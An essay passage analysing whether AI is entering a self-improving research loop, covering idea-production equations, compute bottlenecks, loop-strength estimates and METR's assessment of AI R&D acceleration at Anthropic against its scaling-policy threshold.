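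Someone who expects next year's evidence to raise her estimate should raise it now, so it should be hard to predict whether a good forecaster's next revision will be up or down. By this standard, the forecasters on Metaculus did poorly between 2020 and early 2025. Their date moved closer year after year, so they were probably reacting too slowly to each piece of news. A prophet who postpones the end every time it fails to arrive also revises predictably, but in the opposite direction. The standard fits dates slightly less well than probabilities, because each year that passes without the event rules out the earliest possible dates and pushes the median later, even for someone who has learned nothing else.

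Kurzweil hasn't revised his dates of 2029 and 2045, which he repeated in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), a quarter of a century after he first published the earlier one. By then, more than half of his predictions for 2019 had failed, and machine intelligence was developing by a different route from the one he expected. He may still be right, and keeping a date is reasonable if the evidence has gone as expected. But since so much of the argument for his dates has changed, he should explain what would have led him to revise them.

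None of the forecasters has fully met the requirement to state in advance how they would revise their predictions. Kokotajlo and Lifland come closest, since their model turns new measurements into new dates, but they have also changed both the model and the event it predicts. The scenario's "superhuman coder" is faster and cheaper than the best human programmers, while the "automated coder" of the later updates is a system that could replace all the programmers in an AI company. Comparing the dates from 2025 and 2026 therefore partly means comparing two different predictions, and a reader has to adjust for that before judging how far the forecasters moved.

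## What would a causal account of AI progress have to contain?

When Kokotajlo and Lifland replaced the curve behind *AI 2027* with a model of automated AI research, they began describing the steps that produce the trend instead of extending it. A causal account of AI progress has four steps. Money pays for computing power and researchers. Computing power and researchers produce better algorithms and larger training runs. These produce more capable AI systems. Those systems then help with the research and earn money for more of it, so the cycle repeats. Economists have written equations for these steps and can put rough numbers on most of them. They know least about how much a better AI system adds to research, and the case for an intelligence explosion depends mainly on that number.

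### From money to capability

We need to know how much AI companies spend, on what, and at what prices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the public estimates. Tom Cunningham is an economist at METR, and most of his eight co-authors work at American universities. Staff numbers at the leading companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the computing power used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

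Investors supply most of the money, so this step could fail if they lost confidence. Revenue is catching up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026. But spending that triples every year rises 243-fold in five years, which no economy could sustain for long. Local opposition also ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

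In the next step, researchers use computing power to develop better algorithms. The usual measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. To explain such a gain, we would need to know how many people worked on it and how many experiments they ran. By one estimate, experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. Algorithms would improve more slowly if good ideas became harder to find or if researchers had too little computing power to test them.

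A causal account also needs a scale for capability. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score. Each tenfold increase in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, adds about 15 points. This relationship might not hold if good training data runs short. Companies already have AI systems write practice problems and build virtual environments to train in. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that this works fairly well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but is much less certain to work elsewhere.

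The last step, from capability back to research, is the hardest to measure. Employees can say how much faster they feel they work, but we need to know how much more research the whole company completes. A programmer who writes code ten times as fast may spend the day waiting for an experiment to finish. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will grow as companies add more agents and computing power, because the agents will increasingly repeat one another's work.

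### What scaling laws leave out

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's prediction errors shrink as its makers use more computing power and data to train it. The best known, published by Hoffmann and others at DeepMind in 2022, lets a company use small experiments to work out how large a model to train with a given amount of computing power, and to estimate the error it will get. Scaling laws have held over a wide range of sizes, and people who forecast a singularity often cite them as the reason AI keeps improving.

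Popper explained the broken thread with a law and some facts about the case. A scaling law could be the law in a similar explanation. But we can't use it to predict whether anyone will pay for a training run ten times as large, so a forecast also needs facts about money and chips.

The formula also predicts a model's errors in guessing the next piece of text, but forecasting an intelligence explosion requires predicting the model's ability to do research. A second regularity connects computing power with test scores such as the ECI, but doing well on a test is still different from doing useful research. Companies have published little about how ability scales with reinforcement learning, the training by trial and reward that now follows the text-prediction stage. There is also no agreed theory of why language models follow these formulas. Like the Babylonians with their eclipse cycle, an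 engineer can rely on a scaling law within its tested range without being able to say where it will stop holding.

Most estimates also assume that a better algorithm helps models of every size equally, but research by Hans Gundlach and others suggests that algorithms for the text-prediction stage improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show how this assumption could mislead. In their formula, capability equals training compute multiplied by either training compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. If training compute stays at 10 and efficiency rises from 5 to 10, capability rises from 50 to 100. If efficiency then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 100, so better algorithms would add nothing until training compute also increased.

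They also offer a hopeful explanation of Gundlach's result. Companies expected to have more computing power every year, so they looked for algorithms that suited large models. If computing power stopped growing, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

### The idea-production equation

Economists describe the search for new ideas with an equation from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. Leaving out a constant, it is

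growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *A* is the level of software, such as algorithmic efficiency, and *R* is the research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) shows how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double the pace, because many of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) shows how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and software becomes four times as good, the same researchers improve it at only half the previous percentage rate.

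Computer chips are an example of a positive β. New Things Under the Sun's *Innovation (mostly) Gets Harder* describes how the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues compared progress in chips with the research behind it. The number of transistors on a chip rose by a steady 35 per cent a year, but the effective number of researchers grew nearly 20-fold from 1971. Without that growth in research, progress would have slowed.

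When progress is steady, the two terms of the equation must balance, so λ times the growth rate of *R* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, is therefore the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the effort. For chips, the technology grew by about 35 per cent a year and research by about 7 per cent, so the ratio is roughly 5.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the effective number of AI researchers grows in proportion to the level of software. We can then replace *R* with *A*, which gives

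growth rate of *A* = *A*^λ × *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes twelve.

| λ − β | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
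| −0.2 | 12 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 20.9 |

In the top row, software doubles an unlimited number of times in less than eight years, so the formula has a mathematical singularity. In the bottom row, software never stops improving, and five doublings still make it 32 times as good as it was at the start.

Ideas can therefore become harder to find while progress still accelerates. Thorstad's pond, where each fish takes longer to catch, describes a positive β, but he also needs to show that β is larger than λ. With a return of 5, chips would easily have met the condition for acceleration if transistors could have designed their own successors, but they couldn't. The equation produces a singularity only if doubling *A* doubles the useful research, and this is the assumption to examine in the case of AI.

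### Estimates of the return to research

Several researchers have estimated λ/β for software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied chess programs in 2024. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, an Oxford research group, compared how fast different kinds of software improved with how fast research inputs grew. Davidson and his colleague Thomas Houlden then based an estimate on computer vision, and Ho and Parker Whitfill made estimates for vision and for language models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these figures with his own, based on how cheaply a trained model can do a given task.

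| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

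Most of the central values are a little above 1, and four of the six ranges include values above and below 1. This is weak support for an explosion, but it rules out the view that returns obviously collapse.

Much of the disagreement is about how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, which differ partly because some cover only the text-prediction stage of training and others cover all of it. If research effort triples each year, the return to research is 0.83 when efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, 1 when it grows 3-fold and 2.1 when it grows 10-fold. The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly. If some of the ideas worked only because training runs were getting larger, the same research effort would achieve less with a fixed stock of chips.

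The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have estimated their own model and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, so each unit of progress takes more effort than the last. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* contrasts their view with that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems went from unreliable arithmetic to a celebrated proof in about three years, because persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields help in both. In terms of the equation, Garicano and Imas are saying that β is positive, and Patel is saying that AI will raise *R* enormously. Both claims can be true whether or not λ exceeds β.

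### Work that AI can't do

The equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

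Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks. For an explosion to happen, the share of tasks that AI can perform and the amount of work each chip does on them must both grow fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. Taking on more tasks isn't enough either, because a fixed number of chips would have to cover all of them.

New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains an earlier, stricter result by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. If the tasks left to humans matter enough, automating invention leads to ever faster growth only when the automation is complete. In Tadepalli's model some human tasks always remain, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks quickly.

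How much the tasks left to people hold research back depends on whether extra work on other tasks can partly make up for them. If it can't, and AI performs 90 per cent of tasks, unlimited AI labour raises research output at most tenfold, which is the limit in Thorstad's example of a process with one slow part. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370-fold, so even if people are scarce, they would hardly hold back decades' worth of progress.

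Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and that the lengths of research tasks are distributed like those of the 96 METR tasks he used. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. That seems optimistic, since AI systems complete much shorter tasks in real research at OpenAI than in METR's tests.

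He then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and 49 per cent produced an explosion. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing that the pace of efficiency progress is the unknown that matters most. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which many critics regard as the tightest limit.

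### Can researchers replace computing power?

Patel expects that an automated researcher working at ten times human speed, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. Whether that would produce close to 50 times as much research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), between researchers and computing power. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, and output keeps growing as more are added. If σ is below 1, output approaches a ceiling. In the next table, computing power is fixed and has the same weight as labour.

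| Research labour | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 16.3 | 1.96 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 2.0 |

Both possibilities are plausible. A thoughtful researcher can choose better experiments or learn from smaller ones, but someone eventually has to test the idea on a large model, and better thinking doesn't speed up the chips that run the test.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using data on staff numbers, wages, chip prices and computing power. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per researcher, they are substituting computing for researchers.

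On this basis σ was 2.58, which means that researchers can easily replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of the best models. A researcher may need experiments close in size to the latest model, and one such experiment became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. This change lowered σ to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all. In that case, an explosion would require new ideas to become easier to find as software improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

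The same companies' spending therefore supports opposite conclusions, and the data are too poor to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, following a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's compute that year puts research compute at nine times training compute. The error does not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu say the lower result is especially at risk, because their assumption implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

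Some people reply that researchers can learn about a large model from a small one. If they can extrapolate from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand experiments with the compute that one would take at full size. Whitfill and Wu answer that a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, and that extrapolation would help only if AIs became better at it than people and kept improving. Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but the same algorithms also improve the frontier model that the experiments have to match.

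In the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the 2025 findings as inconclusive and suggest better tests. A company could randomly vary how much labour and computing power its teams get and compare their progress. More cheaply, it could ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Extra AI labour may run into diminishing returns even with enough chips. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while the returns to human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reaches a similar conclusion from experiments with many agents working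 at once. Using more agents solves problems faster, but adding still more soon does little for the hardest problems. In the idea-production equation, such diminishing returns would mean a low λ for AI researchers.

### The strength of the loop

Loop strength combines all these steps into one number, the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement causes. The table traces an initial gain of one unit, such as an idea from a human researcher, around two loops.

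| Round | Total gain, loop strength 0.5 | Total gain, loop strength 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 26 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 187 |

With a loop strength of 0.5, the initial gain doubles and then stops growing, while with a strength of 1.2 it keeps growing. If people and new chips produce steady gains and the weaker loop doubles each of them, AI will improve twice as fast as it would without the loop. A company could therefore see its progress double and still be well short of an explosion.

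A loop strength above 1 doesn't guarantee a mathematical singularity either. If every round takes a year, a strength of 1.2 makes each year's gain 20 per cent larger than the last, which is exponential growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time each round takes rapidly approaches zero. Training a large model takes months and building a data centre takes years, so a causal account also has to include how long each step takes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its equations, along with how much of each gain feeds back into research.

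Cunningham and colleagues calculate loop strength from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1 per cent. If 1 per cent more of one thing gives 0.8 per cent more of the next, and 1 per cent more of that gives 0.5 per cent more of a third, the combined effect is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. So we can multiply the elasticities along the loop:

loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms

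Because the terms multiply, one very small term makes the whole loop weak. That could happen if better algorithms barely raise capability, or if a chip shortage limits what AI researchers can do.

They set the return to research at 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. They also assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as more computing power does, so a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points on the ECI. If each point adds 15 per cent to research effort, those 0.065 points add 1 per cent, which eventually improves algorithms by another 1 per cent. The loop strength is then 1, so 15 per cent per point is the threshold.

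In this model, Anthropic would have reached a self-sustaining acceleration if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, had raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

Nobody has measured the loop strength, but Cunningham and colleagues have roughly estimated it. Anthropic's engineers said that a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Studies in early 2025 had found no clear benefit from AI, and the ECI scores of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which gives a loop strength just under 0.6.

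They consider the fourfold figure an overestimate, and even a real fourfold gain in engineering would increase total research less than fourfold, because research also needs computing power. However, an average over 16 points would not show a recent rise. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| The paper's figures | 0.56 |
| Productivity only doubled | 0.28 |
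| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 1.13 |
| Algorithms improved 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold | 1.18 |

Each alternative is possible, and they give values on both sides of 1. The calculation is therefore good evidence that the loop isn't yet far above the threshold, but poor evidence that it is safely below it. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year, which would make the return to research lower and the loop weaker. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months.

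### How much stronger would it have to be?

In September 2026 Naam wrote that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2 in the terms used here. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues implies that less than a doubling would be enough. Naam still expects very fast progress, and notes that he could be wrong, as many forecasters have been about AI.

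Another method in the 2026 paper can produce either answer. Older data on the trade-off between a model's quality and the computing power needed to run it suggest that one extra ECI point is worth 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. The effect on total research depends on how important AI researchers are to it, which the paper measures by their share of the research budget. If companies spend a tenth of that budget on running AI, the loop strength is 0.1 to 0.2, which matches Naam's range. If they spend half, it is about 0.5 to 1.

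The share is not public, but it has been rising. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the daily value of AI used by the company's median researcher rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. At $600 a day, usage comes to about $150,000 over a working year, which is substantial even compared with a researcher's salary. An estimate of the loop's strength from early 2026 may therefore have been too low by the autumn.

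The two views also imply different speeds. In the simple model, a steady loop of 0.1 to 0.2 makes AI progress 11 to 25 per cent faster than it would be without AI's help, while a loop of 0.56 makes it more than twice as fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the doubling of pace that METR reported at Anthropic in November 2026. If AI caused most of that doubling, it fits the higher figure better. But progress could also speed up when a company begins to use AI heavily, then slow as ideas become harder to find.

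### Narrow capability, broad capability and money

A strong feedback loop might still not transform the world. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only narrow capability. AI systems could keep getting better at optimising training code, where a computer can check the result, while improving slowly at work that needs judgement or data from the physical world. There would then be an intelligence explosion by AI companies' measures, but change outside the laboratory might stay slow enough for people to foresee and control. Narrow progress could also lead to broad capability, for example by producing an algorithm that learns new subjects from very little data.

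The loop might also work for only some parts of AI research. Suppose a model's training cost consists of two equal parts and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper but can't improve the other. The total cost falls by only about half. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, a pattern the paper calls a growth spurt. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip. Anyone who observes a loop strength above 1 for a year therefore still needs to know which improvements produced it and how much further they can go.

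Better AI also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. These money loops add to the research loop, so if the research loop has a strength of 0.56, they would have to contribute another 0.44 for progress to sustain itself. The money loops work more slowly, since companies have to build power supplies and data centres, and they depend on AI being broadly capable enough that customers outside the laboratory will pay for it. An acceleration that relied on them would be easier to see coming, and governments could slow it by restricting construction.

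### The missing data

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could collect and, in their view, feasibly publish. The most useful for judging the strength of the loop are:

- the computing power used to train models since 2024, and how quickly algorithms are improving at several sizes of model;
- the shares of research spending that go to staff, experiments, data and running AI systems, and how fast each is growing;
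- staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and senior people from junior ones;
- the share of technical advances that AI systems produce, and how well they do on real training problems without help;
- randomised trials of how much more research people complete with a better model.

Trials would be especially valuable because they would test how research responds to capability, for which the paper has almost no direct evidence. If a company gave half its teams the new model and half the old one, it could compare the difference between the two groups with the 15 per cent threshold. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the loop was getting stronger.

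Anthropic has shown METR some of its internal data but removed much of the evidence from the public report. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR had no confidence in this conclusion. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the cuts. He said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His worry is reasonable, because anyone who knows which step limits AI progress also knows where to spend money to speed it up. Companies could still publish how they divide their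 spending and the results of trials without revealing their algorithms.

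## Which steps of the self-improvement loop have been observed?

AI companies keep most of these figures private, but by December 2026 outsiders had some evidence on three links of the loop. AI has to speed up research work, faster work has to speed up AI progress, and faster progress has to lead to further acceleration. Good evidence shows that AI helps with at least some research work, though nobody knows how much time it saves. METR has estimated that the pace of progress at one company roughly doubled, but it could not publish most of its evidence. Hardly anything is known about whether faster progress leads to further acceleration.

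### Does AI speed up research work?

In the best-designed study of this link, METR found that AI slowed people down. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on, and those tasks took about 20 per cent longer. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

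The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, and people who know a project well need less help with it. METR therefore began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust its data. Many more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and Becker and colleagues think the data probably understate the benefit of AI as a result. Suppose AI halves the working time of half of programmers and makes no difference to the rest. If everyone who benefits refuses to join, the trial will find that AI has no effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who joined, and it could not time tasks reliably when a programmer had several AI agents working at once.

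The refusals suggest that programmers value AI, but the programmers in the first trial also valued it, even though it slowed them down. Surveys of staff have the same weakness. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that used a survey of how staff worked with its models, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

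By October, Anthropic staff who answered informal Slack polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. The programmers in the 2025 trial thought their tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI as without it, but the tasks actually took about 1.2 times as long, so they overrated AI by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overrate it by the same factor, their real gain is still about eightfold. Infobae reports that METR called the polls very weak evidence for other reasons: people answered them with little effort, and a company doesn't speed up as much as each person's own work does.

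Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. But this share doesn't measure how fast the work gets done. If a programmer who used to write 100 lines a day still writes them and also accepts 400 from Claude, Claude's share is 80 per cent whether or not anyone needed the extra lines.

A more direct measure is the share of Anthropic's research work that Claude leads. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this share rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter in August, though people still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an error in how the models judge research would affect the result. OpenAI's data on its own staff, which Naam compared with METR's time horizon, were less dramatic.

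In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents can carry out a research project by themselves. They used "shadow evaluations", in which agents work on the same question as human researchers without seeing the researchers' paper. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 designed and conducted the experiments and evaluated the results. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the agents' work and rejected it in both cases. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

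The agents managed the engineering but failed at the research decisions, the stage that matters most. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes how they ignored feedback and kept going after an approach had plainly failed. Kirgis and colleagues concluded that agents can't arrive at a good set of hypotheses, or decide what evidence would settle a question, through a series of small improvements. Two papers are a very small sample, the judges may have preferred their own approach to the problem, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Still, this is the most direct test of autonomous AI research that anyone outside the companies has published.

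Despite this failure, they could still speed up research a lot. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research there mainly by assisting people and makes few contributions of its own. A model that can't tell when to abandon a hypothesis can still help a researcher who makes that judgment. One Anthropic researcher, quoted by Rodriguez, said promising directions had turned up because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

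### Does faster work speed up AI progress?

Only data from inside an AI company can answer this question well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work with such data. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff numbers and Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies, though they give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

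METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The data include three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not released. thezvi notes that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

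The result also depends on the comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, although Rodriguez says almost every version came out near two. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, in which case part of its acceleration would not be a general speed-up in AI. Or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models, in which case the comparison would understate its progress.

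The philosopher Toby Ord reached a similar figure with a different argument. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If we allow for that jump, he argues, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

| Estimate of Anthropic's speed-up | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
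| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Ord, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (plausibly 1.3–3) |

Buck Shlegeris, a researcher in AI safety, replied to Ord that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the rest of the evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. Tadepalli, whose simulations of an explosion gave mixed results, tried to cast doubt on METR's finding with public data but ended up convinced by it. But Ord is right that the published scores fit a speed-up of 1.4 about as well as one of 1.9. A reader who prefers the higher figure is mostly trusting METR's judgement of evidence that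 only METR and Anthropic have seen.

METR was free to publish its general conclusions, but it said Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The full evidence might not have settled the matter. Much of what was removed had several plausible interpretations, and the people who worked on the project disagreed, although most arrived at a figure of about two.

The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and guesses that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from AI (a figure unrelated to the 80 per cent of merged code). Rodriguez points out that the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to program by itself for hours. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so the starting date is weak evidence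 for AI's role. The duration of the faster pace is stronger evidence, because a hiring spree, new data or a lucky discovery could have started the acceleration but would be less likely to sustain it for a year.

METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks, so it may overstate how fast models are improving at work such as choosing what to study. AECI can also understate progress. Rodriguez reports that AI's scores in mathematics are rising hardly any faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

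### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version.

She starts from the fact that capability grows through both larger training runs and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half a unit of progress a year, the total is one unit. Doubling that total while training compute's contribution stays the same would require algorithms to contribute one and a half units, three times as much as before. If algorithms accounted for two-thirds of normal progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast as before.

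Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √labour × √experiment compute

If experiment compute stays the same, researchers must do nine times as much work for algorithms to improve three times as fast. AI may not account for all of the speed-up, so Cotra puts the range at four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so she raises her estimate for October 2026 to about ten. A tenfold uplift is like giving each researcher ten days to work for every calendar day, rather than a team of ten.

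Cotra notes that this agrees well with the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls, but the polls are weak self-reported evidence and her figure depends on her formula. The formula assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether they can, and got opposite answers. If researchers could not make up for the shortage at all, no amount of labour would triple algorithmic progress with the same experiment compute, and METR's result would need an explanation other than faster researchers.

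### Had Anthropic crossed its own line?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In Cotra's summary, the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI research automation is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same risk report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

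The evidence changed between August and November. According to Infobae, METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer models. But most of the disagreement is about how to interpret the threshold of doubling the pace of progress. If AI caused 80 per cent of an increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7. Anthropic is therefore still below the threshold if AI has to double the pace by itself. Cotra asks only whether progress has doubled and whether AI is a plausible reason, and on her reading Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's estimate can't settle a case this close, because its margin of error runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

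In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL.

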